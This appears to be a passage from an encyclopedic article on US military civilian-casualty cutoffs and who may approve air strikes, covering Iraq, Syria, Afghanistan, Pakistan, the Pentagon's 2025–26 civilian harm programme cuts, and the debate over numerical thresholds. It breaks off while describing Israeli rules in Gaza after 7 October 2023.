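In the autumn of 2015 the Pentagon changed both the threshold for expected civilian deaths and who could approve a strike. Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland had taken command of the war against Islamic State in September, and in October Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a more aggressive strategy to retake the Iraqi city of Ramadi, put more pressure on Raqqa in Syria, and mount more raids on the group's leaders. Commanders also wanted to hit the banks and oil facilities that funded the group, and civilians worked in or visited many of these places.

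Six anonymous defence officials described the new system to Military Times. Central Command had previously decided on missions with a higher risk to civilians. Now MacFarland could approve more of them himself, because targets could disappear while his staff waited for an answer. The cutoff became a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. It went up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas, and the most senior of the six said it was 10 or more in pockets of Ramadi. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. One official said the riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

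A second anonymous account gives a similar number. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News about a conversation in 2015 with a team in the special operations drone programme. When someone asked how the team decided how many civilians near a target were too many, a soldier said they could shoot as long as the number was under 10. The soldier seems to have treated the cutoff as a test of whether a strike was acceptable. BuzzFeed News also mentioned reports that the cutoff in Iraq had risen to 5, though those reports may refer to a different set of targets.

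Gersten, by then MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence, is the main named witness for this period. He told Defense Daily that he sometimes needed approval for a strike with an estimate of 14 or 15. At first he asked MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command instead. Gersten then had to wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, and by his account Austin always agreed. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike above the cutoff would have gone to the Secretary of Defense or the President by default. If Gersten's requests stopped with Austin, somebody must have delegated that authority to him, and the exception for delegation seems to have mattered at least as much as the default rule.

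The next change came in December 2016, two months into the battle for Mosul and before the assault on the western half of the city. Lieutenant General Townsend, MacFarland's successor, delegated approval authority to subordinates. One of them, John Richardson, a one-star Army general based at Erbil, held the authority for the strike that killed more than 100 civilians in western Mosul the following March.

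The Cipher Brief's analysis held that only the approval authority had moved. Defense Daily later reported that the cutoff for most targets had been zero until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016, which suggests that the cutoff rose too, but it gave no new figure. Either change would have a similar effect, since fewer strikes would reach a senior commander.

The table sets out the reported cutoffs. Most of them rest on anonymous officials or have no stated source.

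| Theatre | Date | Cutoff | Approver, where reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, invasion | 2003 | 30 | – | Leaked documents and press research |
| Iraq, surge | From 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | – | One anonymous former officer |
| Afghanistan, surge | 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | – | For 9, the same anonymous officer; for 1, no stated source |
| Iraq | After 2010 | 6 | – | No stated source |
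| Iraq, Al Hatra | March 2015 | 0 | Central Command for riskier strikes | Declassified report for the cutoff; anonymous officials for the approver |
| Iraq and Syria | Late 2015 to spring 2016 | Up to 10, or more in parts of Ramadi | Task force commander; above him, Central Command or the White House | Anonymous officials, except for Central Command's role, which a named officer described |
| Iraq | 2016 | 5 | – | Anonymous officials |
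| Iraq, Mosul | From December 2016 | Not public | Subordinates of the task force commander | Military investigation and press analysis |

The estimate for the two buildings in the earlier example was 16 by night and 8 by day. Under the cutoff used in 2003, the usual commander could have approved the attack at any hour. Under a cutoff of 9 or 10, he could have approved it only by day. Under a cutoff of 6 or less, he would have needed higher approval at any time.

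### The removal of cutoffs in 2018

The Pentagon stopped using casualty cutoffs in 2018 and removed them from the next edition of the instruction, CJCSI 3160.01C. Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, later told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Some former officials and civilian-protection groups disagree.

The department has not released the later editions, so the current trigger for higher review is not public. Some tests from the 2015 edition may remain because they don't need a casualty cutoff. Under that edition, a target could be sensitive because of its political consequences, its distance from a border or the chance of a toxic release. Commanders presumably still receive a casualty estimate, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches level 5 casualty analysis. Removing cutoffs from the general method would not prevent a president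 or regional commander from setting one in the orders for a single operation, as in the veterans' example in Just Security of a strike that needs a one-star general's approval.

Without a numerical cutoff, though, somebody has to decide that a strike is sensitive enough to refer to a higher authority. A cutoff could force a commander to refer a strike because of an analyst's estimate, even if the commander would have preferred not to. That is probably the main practical difference, and how much it matters depends on how willing commanders are to refer difficult strikes when no rule requires it.

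While the Pentagon was drafting a new policy on civilian harm, officials discussed whether to bring back cutoffs or adopt a non-numerical measure. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises PAX, told Defense Daily that the United States, NATO and other allies had already moved beyond cutoffs to "civilian harm mitigation". He meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, and paying victims, with the lessons going back into training. This approach could protect civilians better than a cutoff does, but the cycle Garlasco described doesn't determine who must approve a particular strike.

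### Strikes outside war zones

Separate presidential rules cover counterterrorism strikes in places where the United States is not openly at war. Obama's 2013 Presidential Policy Guidance, which introduced the rule requiring "near certainty" of no civilian casualties, gave officials in Washington a large role in reviewing plans and proposed targets.

The near-certainty rule differs from a cutoff of zero, though the two are easy to confuse. A zero cutoff sends a strike with one expected casualty to a more senior person, who may approve it, whereas the 2013 guidance ruled the strike out unless the President made an exception. The confusion somewhat affected public debate, because the White House spoke of avoiding all civilian casualties in its drone campaigns while commanders in Iraq and Syria worked under looser rules. According to BuzzFeed News, the administration had acknowledged that the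 drone standards might not always apply there.

In 2017 Trump replaced Obama's guidance with a document called *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*, which gave commanders more freedom to strike without seeking Washington's approval each time. Biden tightened the rules again in a 2022 policy memorandum. Some high-profile air strikes under Biden needed approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025).

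In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth met senior officers of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that loosened the rules again. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the directive reduced policy constraints and White House oversight for air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. The directive also widened the range of people whom forces could target. Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* reported that many strikes and raids now needed only lower-level approval. The details come from unnamed officials, but Hegseth confirmed the CBS report on social media with the word "Correct".

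According to an official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, high-ranking officers under the new system can order a strike without asking the White House if the target already has an official terrorist designation. Political leaders therefore decide once, when they designate the target, and do not have to consider the circumstances of each strike, including who is near the target that day.

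The same official said that military leaders had found the Biden White House's involvement excessive and too slow for targets that might soon disappear. Unnamed defence officials had given the same reason for the delegation to MacFarland about nine years earlier. The complaint is reasonable when the target is a man who will be in a car for five minutes, but weaker when it is a building that will still be there next week. A rule that lowers the level of approval for both gives up more oversight than the need for speed justifies.

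### The civilian harm programme

By the time of the 2025 directive, the Pentagon had spent more than two years building a programme to reduce civilian harm and was about to dismantle most of it. The programme was meant to give commanders better information about civilians before they approved a strike and to make sure that someone investigated afterwards, but it did not set approval levels.

Its legal basis goes back to July 2016, when an executive order by President Obama directed the department to review incidents with civilian casualties and take steps to prevent more. In a law for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of policy on civilian casualties. Progress was slow until 2021, when the department began reviewing two cases in Syria, the battle for Raqqa and a later strike at Baghouz, in 2019, that killed dozens of civilians.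 Both reviews found that the department had no codified policy for preventing civilian harm or dealing with its consequences, according to *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023).

Austin, by then Defense Secretary, ordered the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* in January 2022 and released it that August. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the armed forces were supposed to finish by the end of September 2025. Congress also required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training. In December 2023 the Pentagon followed the plan with a permanent instruction, DoDI 3000.17.

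At its height the civilian-protection programme had just under 200 staff, many of them in the regional commands. They tried to understand civilian life around possible targets. As Defense One reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), they sometimes also acted as a "red team", arguing against a proposed strike so that the commander would hear the objections. This gave commanders some of the scrutiny that a higher headquarters might otherwise provide, without the delay of a formal referral.

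The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not name the offices with primary responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

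In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three. The heads of the commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, which the Joint Chiefs had found to be the cause of most collateral damage incidents. Only the Army's civilian leadership supported closing the programme.

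Hegseth went much further than most commanders had advised. The staff fell to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command had one person left when the war with Iran began in February 2026. The Daily Herald reported that the leaders of the Civilian Protection Center learned the Pentagon intended to halt all work on civilian harm, although only Congress could formally close the centre. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later told the Army's leader that the department was breaking the law, according to Army Times in *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

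The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded more cautiously in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own 2023 instruction, which federal law requires it to have. It noted that Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposed changes as of April 2026. The instruction remained in force, and no formal order had abolished the programme. But officials had ended the data system's funding, stopped the steering committee's meetings and reassigned or lost most of the specialists, leaving few people to carry out the instruction.

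Together, the cuts and the looser strike rules let officers at a lower level approve more strikes with less specialist advice. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel described this combination in Allam (2026), *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, along with broader categories of permitted targets. Their accounts alone do not show that the cuts caused particular deaths. On the first day of the war with Iran, for example, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the military's investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame. A larger civilian-protection staff might have caught the error, but nobody has shown that it would have.

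The school strike increased the pressure to restore the programme. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, proposed to Hegseth that the department rebuild it with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original number and almost exactly what nine of the commanders had chosen a year earlier. Under the proposal, all the regional commands could have specialists again, and the Civilian Protection Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported the proposal, according to Defense One.

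In his written response to the inspector general, Colby said reviews of the centre and the policy were under way, but he did not accept that the department needed a plan to make sure it complied with the law. In August 2026 the restoration was still only a possibility. The following month a multinational group on protecting civilians in war met at NATO headquarters in Belgium. Allam and Rose reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) that the United States, which had helped to found the group, sent no delegation.

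## The dispute over fixed cutoffs and commanders' judgement

Most people who argue about casualty cutoffs agree that commanders should try to spare civilians and that the law sets no figure. They disagree about whether a number chosen before the fighting starts helps or hinders commanders in making good decisions.

### The case for a number

Sarah Holewinski advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later ran Human Rights Watch's Washington office. She told Defense Daily that a cutoff works as a "forcing mechanism". To set one, senior people have to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept in a particular war. Without one, troops will still tolerate some civilian harm, but the amount may vary between headquarters, and nobody senior will have chosen it.

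That is a good argument for deciding something in advance, though not necessarily a number. Holewinski herself allowed for "something like that", and requiring a chapter on civilians in every campaign plan might force the same discussion. A number can also be used to end discussion. According to Gersten, the officers who devised the first cutoffs wanted to do this because lawyers kept questioning their decisions.

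Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, a British non-profit that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, said that when leaders set a cutoff of 1 or 5, their subordinates understand what they want and civilian harm comes down. General appeals for care are easier to ignore. In June 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called it a "general reminder to the force", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Three months earlier, Hegseth had promised that "no stupid rules of engagement" would affect the war with Iran. An officer who heard both messages would have to guess how much risk to civilians his superiors would accept, whereas with a cutoff of 5 he would at least know when he had to ask for approval.

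Woods also thinks that those who direct air strikes need checks, because they are often too far away to understand the harm they do. Troops on the ground, by contrast, meet the people who live there. But the senior officer who receives a referral is usually even further away, and can check the first commander only if he has more time, better information or less of a stake in the strike.

### The case for judgement

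Proportionality compares expected harm with expected military advantage, but a cutoff is based only on the harm. Gersten thinks this makes a cutoff a poor substitute for a commander's judgement. He argues that a number fixed months earlier can't account for confusion and split-second timing, whereas commanders spend their careers learning to make such decisions and live with the consequences.

His objection is strongest against a single cutoff for a whole theatre. American forces often had several cutoffs, with a far higher one for Osama bin Laden than for a low-level commander, so somebody had already weighed the target's value, at least roughly. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff, a more senior person could weigh it again. But rough categories fit some targets badly. A low-level commander on his way to set off a truck bomb matters more than his rank suggests, and he may reach his destination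 before anyone can revise the cutoff.

Much of the critics' case is about delay. Gersten said a full discussion of a target could take hours. According to Military Times, the vast majority of strikes in Iraq and Syria were dynamic, so staff often didn't have that long.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the air operations centre for the Afghan war in October 2001, objects that cutoffs are too strict. He told Defense Daily that the zero cutoff used against Islamic State "far exceeds the standards of international law". The law does allow some expected civilian deaths, but so did the written procedure for a zero cutoff, which only referred such strikes to someone else for a decision. Some officers, however, seem to have treated the cutoff more like a ban. Colonel Scott Murray, who led deliberate targeting against Islamic State until 2015, told Airwars that the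 "default answer was zero civilian casualties" for all deliberate strikes. Deptula's objection applies more to that practice than to the written procedure.

He also argues that excessive caution prolongs wars by giving the enemy "the gift of time", which Islamic State used to commit atrocities. A former officer told Military Times that soon after the bombing of Syria began in September 2014, commanders had located seven buildings in Raqqa that Islamic State used as headquarters, but did not strike them because civilians were too close. The group held the city for another three years.

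It is much less certain that bombing those seven buildings would have shortened the war. Murray pointed out in 2017 that strikes on Raqqa finally had a chance of leading to success on the ground, which suggests that earlier strikes would have achieved less. If so, how much caution hinders a campaign depends heavily on whether friendly troops are close enough to take advantage of a strike.

Deptula's last argument is that if the law banned every attack that was certain to kill civilians, fighters would use civilians as human shields, as many already do. A low cutoff could have the same effect even if it is secret, because fighters can see which buildings survive.

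However, an enemy can also gain from strikes that kill civilians. A senior official told Military Times that Islamic State flew its flags over residential buildings to attract air strikes and blame the coalition for the deaths. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force (ISAF) recorded a significant fall in enemy attacks within a kilometre of populated areas between January 2010 and October 2012, when its rules on air strikes were strict. Many things could explain that fall, but it isn't what one would expect if the rules were drawing fighters into villages.

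The Pentagon dropped cutoffs in 2018 because it considered them ineffective, and it called the change one of the lessons of the war against Islamic State. But the public evidence from that war supports more than one conclusion.

### Garlasco's objection

Garlasco's more basic complaint, he told Defense Daily, is that in more than 20 years working on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the deaths it expected with the deaths that followed. When he helped choose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team used old census figures, which he believes biased the results. If estimates are too high, the military is holding back needlessly, and if they are too low, it should be using less force or finding another way to attack. Until somebody checks, the military is applying an exact cutoff to estimates of unknown accuracy.

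This is probably the most serious objection to cutoffs, but it doesn't favour unaided judgement either, because a commander without a cutoff still relies on the same estimate. An inaccurate estimate may also be good enough to rank strikes. A strike with an estimate of 30 is probably more dangerous than one with an estimate of 3, even if both figures are wrong.

Ranking does not help when nobody knows that a building is full of civilians. Planners made no field estimate before the March 2017 strike in west Mosul, according to another Defense Daily article. Two snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside, but more than 100 were. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known they were there. A cutoff could not have helped,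 because there was no estimate to compare with it.

### The tactical directives in Afghanistan

Hegseth put the critics' case most bluntly when he promised senior officers an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" (Washington Examiner, *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*). A reply, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), cites General McChrystal's July 2009 directive in Afghanistan as a well-documented case in which tighter rules helped.

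The published parts of the directive contain no casualty cutoff. McChrystal limited air strikes on homes and told leaders to weigh the gain from a strike against civilian casualties. He also wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) describes the directive as building on earlier tactics but much clearer about close air support (air strikes near friendly troops). The Afghan experience can therefore test Woods's claim that clear limits from the top save lives, but it can't show that those limits should be numerical.

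The first results suggested a sharp fall in civilian deaths. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported NATO figures showing that coalition forces killed 19 civilians from the beginning of July to late August 2009, down from 151 in roughly the same period of 2008. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2008 period included the air strikes on the village of Azizabad, where even the American investigation counted 33 civilian casualties. The fall is still steep without Azizabad, but it covers only eight weeks.

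*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) uses ISAF's records from January 2009 to January 2010. It divides the number of civilians whom ISAF killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents, so that a lull in the fighting would not look like greater care. The rate halved, from about one casualty in every 25 incidents to one in every 50. In the year after the directive, casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

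The rate began to fall in late May, more than a month before McChrystal issued the directive and before he had taken command, which makes it hard to credit the directive's text for the decline. Felter and Shapiro attribute the fall to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties. They had no comparison group, and Felter had led the ISAF team that helped explain the policy to the troops.

Earlier written restrictions had achieved little. Christopher Kolenda, a former task force commander who advised three ISAF commanders, notes in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (War on the Rocks) that ISAF had issued directives on protecting civilians since 2007. Its forces still killed more civilians in 2008 than in any other year of the war. That suggests orders work better when the commander keeps insisting on them. Under McChrystal and his successors, ISAF also improved its training and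 casualty tracking, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

UN casualty figures allow a comparison of air operations over a longer period. The last column shows deaths per sortie on which aircraft released at least one weapon.

| Year | Sorties releasing weapons | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 such sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 7.0 |
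| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 6.4 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 8.4 |

Almost all the improvement came between 2009 and 2010. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) covers ISAF-caused casualties from 2010 to 2013, so its data begin after the large fall. This helps to explain its less encouraging finding that the total fell but the trend depended on the tactic. The Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the paper adds that close air support caused the largest share of the deaths and that airpower did not become less lethal.

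ISAF killed fewer civilians in the first half of 2010 than in the same months of 2009, with deaths from air strikes down 64%, but the total number of civilians killed rose, according to UN figures in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Miscarriage of Civilian Protection*. Felter and Shapiro, who favour restraint, concede that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban. They think this probably contributed to the rise, because the Taliban caused most civilian deaths. Their reasoning is much the same as Deptula's argument about time. However, fighting was also spreading as more foreign troops arrived, which may explain some of the rise.

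Civilian deaths can also lead to more violence later. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* describes a study of ISAF incidents that killed or wounded two Afghans on average. Districts where one occurred had six more clashes over the next six weeks than similar districts. Shortland and colleagues cite a much smaller effect of one extra attack over the same period. Felter and Shapiro report that a typical coalition-caused incident in Iraq led to about two more attacks in a district over two weeks, and to 1.6 fewer tips from residents of the province in the following week. All of these estimates show an increase in violence, though its size is uncertain. Felter and Shapiro don't expect the effect to matter much in a conventional war between states, where armies depend less on local people for information.

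### The near-certainty rule in Pakistan

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, attempted a more formal test using American drone strikes in Pakistan before and after Obama's officials began to require near certainty that no civilians would die. They fitted one trend to monthly deaths before the change and another to deaths after it, then measured the gap between the two at the changeover. That gap is the effect of the rule if nothing else that affected civilian deaths changed abruptly at that point.

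They dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced the policy, and estimated that it saved about 12 civilian lives a month. Civilian deaths averaged 11.9 a month before that date and 1.7 afterwards. Less frequent strikes account for only part of the fall, since deaths per strike also dropped, from about 2.3 to 0.5.

The choice of date is a weakness. The researchers relied on interviews with former officials, but also searched the casualty data for the point where the trend broke. A test at a date chosen partly because deaths fell there is likely to find a fall. The result also misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance in the researchers' most cautious calculation. If the rule had no effect, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was about 7% using the 22 months on either side of the date and 14% using 48.

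Better technology is a rival explanation for the drop. Another War on the Rocks article describes how the United States bought more capable drones and employed more analysts and linguists in the same period. These gradual improvements should produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop, so the drop, if it is real, supports the researchers' explanation.

In the Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties during Drone Strikes*, the same researchers wrote that the policy had almost eliminated civilian casualties. That slightly overstates its effect, since *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, by the American research organisation CNA, found that about 8% of strikes since 2011 still appeared to harm civilians, though the share fell sharply in 2013. The rule was also easier to follow in Pakistan than it would have been in Mosul, because the drone crews had no American infantry on the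 ground waiting for help.

### Looser rules in Iraq and Syria

In Iraq and Syria, by contrast, commanders gained more freedom in late 2015, again in December 2016, and once more after President Trump took office in January 2017. Airwars estimated that coalition strikes killed roughly 80 civilians a month under Obama and more than 360 a month in Trump's first six months. Airwars (2018) then published figures for the whole of 2017, using the lowest credible death toll for each incident. The 2016 figures for each country are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the percentage changes.

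| | Strikes, 2016 | Strikes, 2017 | Deaths, 2016 | Deaths, 2017 | Deaths per 100 strikes, 2016 | Deaths per 100 strikes, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 4,600 | 3,348 | about 600 | 1,128 | 13 | 34 |
| Syria | about 3,200 | 8,225 | 641 | 2,786 | 20 | 34 |
| Total | 7,779 | 11,573 | 1,243 | 3,923 | 16 | 34 |

More bombing can't fully explain the rise in civilian deaths. In Iraq, civilian deaths rose by 87% even though the coalition carried out 28% fewer strikes. The true rise may be larger, because Airwars left out at least 4,500 deaths in Iraq that Iraqi forces or Islamic State might have caused instead.

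The coalition attributed the civilian deaths to the cities where it was fighting. West Mosul had more people than the east of the city, and its buildings were older and closer together. The same bomb dropped under the same rules will kill about twice as many people if twice as many are in the building. The effect of fighting there is hard to separate from that of the new war plan, because the assault on west Mosul began on 19 February 2017 and Defense Secretary James Mattis delivered the plan to Trump eight days later.

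Syria is the harder case for the coalition because Airwars recorded a fivefold increase in likely deaths there before the assault on Raqqa city began in June. In March alone, at least 314 civilians died, nearly all of them in the surrounding province, while the fighting was still in smaller towns and villages. But the campaign had changed there too, as local allies advancing towards the city called in more strikes and American troops on the ground needed protection. A single disputed strike on a school also accounts for a sizeable part of the March total. Human Rights Watch counted at least 40 dead, while the coalition denied killing any civilians there.

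The two sides also disagree about what changed in the rules. The Intercept's *Civilian Casualties Soared in Iraq and Syria in 2017* (2018) noted that the Pentagon maintained that the formal rules of engagement had stayed the same, even though Mattis said that decisions on air strikes had moved to lower-level commanders. Mattis also described a new tactic of surrounding Islamic State in its strongholds instead of driving it out of them. This probably brought more of the fighting into cities. If so, the density of the areas where fighting took place was partly a result of policy, and adjusting the casualty figures for urban density would also remove some of the policy's effect.

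Tom Malinowski, a senior State Department official under Obama, thought leaders who stressed the value of Mosul and Raqqa and said less about civilians would affect their officers' judgement. He also expected deaths to rise as the fighting entered cities, and said he could not separate the two effects. A better test would compare similar strikes in similar neighbourhoods under different cutoffs. The sliding scale of late 2015 may have produced such strikes, but the records needed to compare them are not public.

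The "strong evidence" Woods cites that lower cutoffs help civilians is weaker than he suggests. Studies of Afghanistan and Pakistan reasonably support the view that stricter limits, enforced by leaders who care about them, reduce the deaths a force causes, but none of these studies isolates the effect of a numerical cutoff.

### Whether restraint endangered troops

McChrystal accepted that his policy "entails risk to our troops". An Army Ranger officer gave Felter and Shapiro an example. A platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. Grenades and anti-tank rounds failed against the thick walls, so the platoon asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter. Its superiors refused and told it to withdraw.

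Troops sometimes blamed the directive for other failures. In September 2009, fighters ambushed an American and Afghan patrol near Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, and killed five Americans. Survivors believed that headquarters had denied them fire support partly because of the directive. The Army's investigation found instead that the causes were poor planning, weak leadership in the command post and confused reporting.

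Kolenda looked at American deaths in ground fighting per soldier deployed, because he reasoned that troops in firefights are the most likely to need air strikes and artillery. The rate was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. But the choice of years matters, because he also reports that the rate fell by 22% between 2010 and 2012. That implies it had risen by about 19% between 2006 and 2010, so it peaked in 2010, the first full year of McChrystal's rules.

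Kolenda's explanation is that newly arrived troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. Military spokesmen had said much the same in August 2009, when troop deaths reached a record. The account is plausible and closely resembles the coalition's account of Mosul, where officials also attributed a rise in deaths to where their forces were fighting. Anyone who accepts one without better data should probably be willing to accept the other.

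Roadside and suicide bombs make it harder to attribute total American losses to the rules. They caused about 60% of deaths from hostile action in 2010, and air support could have prevented few of those. Restraint may have reduced the danger from bombs in some places. Felter and Shapiro describe a Marine battalion in Helmand that held its fire in January 2010 while a crowd threw rocks and bricks, injuring several Marines. Over the following months, the battalion was among the best units in the country at finding buried explosives, largely because residents told the Marines where the bombs were. This is only one battalion, but its experience is consistent with the Iraqi evidence on tips.

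### Trust in the estimate and the value of senior review

Woods and Garlasco agree that the military doesn't learn enough from its errors, but they disagree about what to do. Woods said he might be "more relaxed" about losing cutoffs if estimates were accurate and commanders received proper feedback. Until then, he wants a fixed cutoff. Garlasco sees little purpose in a cutoff that depends on an untested figure, and would put the effort into tracking and investigating harm. The Pentagon regards its estimates as rigorous but its old cutoffs as useless. Those views are consistent only if commanders make better use of a good estimate without a fixed cutoff.

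The other disagreement is about what a more senior officer contributes. Kori Schake, a former official on George W. Bush's National Security Council, told Airwars that she doubted the military was any less careful "without the White House second guessing them". Gersten's experience of superiors who always agreed also suggests that review at a higher level adds little.

General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, treated the standard for a strike and the layers of approval as separate matters. He found that some subordinates had added restrictions and ordered them to stop unless he approved, according to extracts of his directive published by US Central Command. At the same time, he tightened the main rule, requiring troops to confirm that no civilians were present before using air strikes or artillery, except in self-defence. Kolenda reports that civilian deaths caused by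 international forces fell by 41% between 2010 and 2012, while American deaths in ground fighting also declined. Many other things changed over that period, but nothing in the figures suggests that the extra layers had been protecting civilians.

They also don't show that senior review is worthless. A general who sees only the same estimate and video as the officer calling him can add little except delay, but he can add more if he has another drone to send or knows that the target will still be there in the morning.

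## The objection that cutoffs make civilian deaths acceptable, and Israel's practice in Gaza

Some writers think casualty cutoffs can weaken restraint, though most supporters and critics treat them as a form of restraint and argue over whether they are a good one. In these writers' view, once an officer knows he may approve any strike with an estimate of up to ten casualties, ten starts to look normal, and he stops asking whether the strike could be done with two. The soldier in the American drone programme who said his team could shoot as long as the number was under ten seems to have thought this way.

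Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, discusses the worry that an upper limit obscures the legal duty to avoid or at least minimise any civilian harm, and the more severe worry that it could work as a "license to kill". He raises the second worry only as a possibility, which he thinks a British inquiry into alleged killings by special forces in Afghanistan will have to consider.

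### From limit to allowance

The mild form of the objection is easiest to see in planning. With a cutoff of 30, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a planner whose estimate is 34 civilian deaths has a reason to try a smaller bomb, a different hour or another aimpoint until the estimate falls to 30. The cutoff does some good if these changes make people safer. But it gives the planner no reason to reduce the estimate further, to 12 for example, although the law requires every feasible precaution whatever the estimate.

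A planner may also be able to lower the estimate without making anyone much safer, by moving the aimpoint a few yards, as in the earlier two-building example. If planners did this often, their estimates would bunch just under the cutoff. An inspector with access to the files could look for that pattern, but the files are secret.

The political scientist Neta Crawford, in *Accountability for Killing*, places the responsibility on organisations. According to Devitt (2022), Crawford distinguishes between genuine accidents, civilian deaths that commanders accept in exchange for a military gain, and what she calls systemic collateral damage. Nobody intends the systemic deaths, but they follow predictably from rules of engagement, standard procedures and choices of weapon. Crawford thinks armed forces wrongly class them as accidents or as an unavoidable part of war, and tend to blame individual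 soldiers when too many civilians die. A casualty cutoff is one of the rules she has in mind. An officer who approves a strike with an estimate of 9 civilian deaths under a cutoff of 10 has followed his orders, so much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the cutoff.

If organisations cause deaths through their rules, they can prevent some by changing the rules, so the objection doesn't lead directly to abolishing cutoffs. Crawford credits the US military with preventing deaths this way when it saw that civilian deaths were reducing its local support.

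The title of *665*, by the architect Eyal Weizman (2012), is one less than the number of the beast, a joke about people who calculate how to make an evil slightly smaller. Weizman argues that choosing a "lesser evil" excuses acts that would otherwise be unacceptable, because people compare only the options in front of them and, with each new calculation, ignore everything that came before.

Weizman's main example is Israel's attack on Gaza in the winter of 2008–9. Military lawyers were more involved in it than in any earlier Israeli war, and he thinks they helped make the destruction possible. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the military's international law department, said that states can change international law by repeatedly breaking it. If criminal law worked the same way, he added, "the legal speed limit would be 115 kilometres an hour". Lawyers could also affect who counted as a civilian.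 According to Weizman, someone who answered a warning call and stayed at home counted as a voluntary human shield, and planners left voluntary shields out of the proportionality calculation.

Weizman shows convincingly that lawyers can widen what an army allows itself to do, but not that the army would have killed fewer people without them. A government determined to use more force could have ignored the lawyers.

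Two retired American officers, General Charles Wald and Lieutenant Colonel Geoffrey Corn, defend cutoffs in an article for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA). Wald is the commander whom a lawyer stopped from firing on Mullah Omar's party in 2001. They argue that a cutoff determines only who may approve a strike, and that the commander must still judge whether each strike is proportionate. They deny that the cutoff is a quota, and complain that critics list the deadliest strikes but not the ones that commanders called off.

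That accurately describes the written procedure, at least in the American instruction. Whether officers follow it under pressure is a factual question, and Israel's war in Gaza is the most important recent test.

### Israeli cutoffs before and after 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli military issued an order that changed who could approve strikes in Gaza and how many civilians they could put at risk. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing dozens of military records. More than 25 of those interviewed had helped select or vet targets.

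According to the findings summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), mid-ranking officers gained the authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. They could now attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the men were alone outside. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers generally had to know that a strike would cause no civilian casualties. Sometimes they could risk five deaths, and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post.

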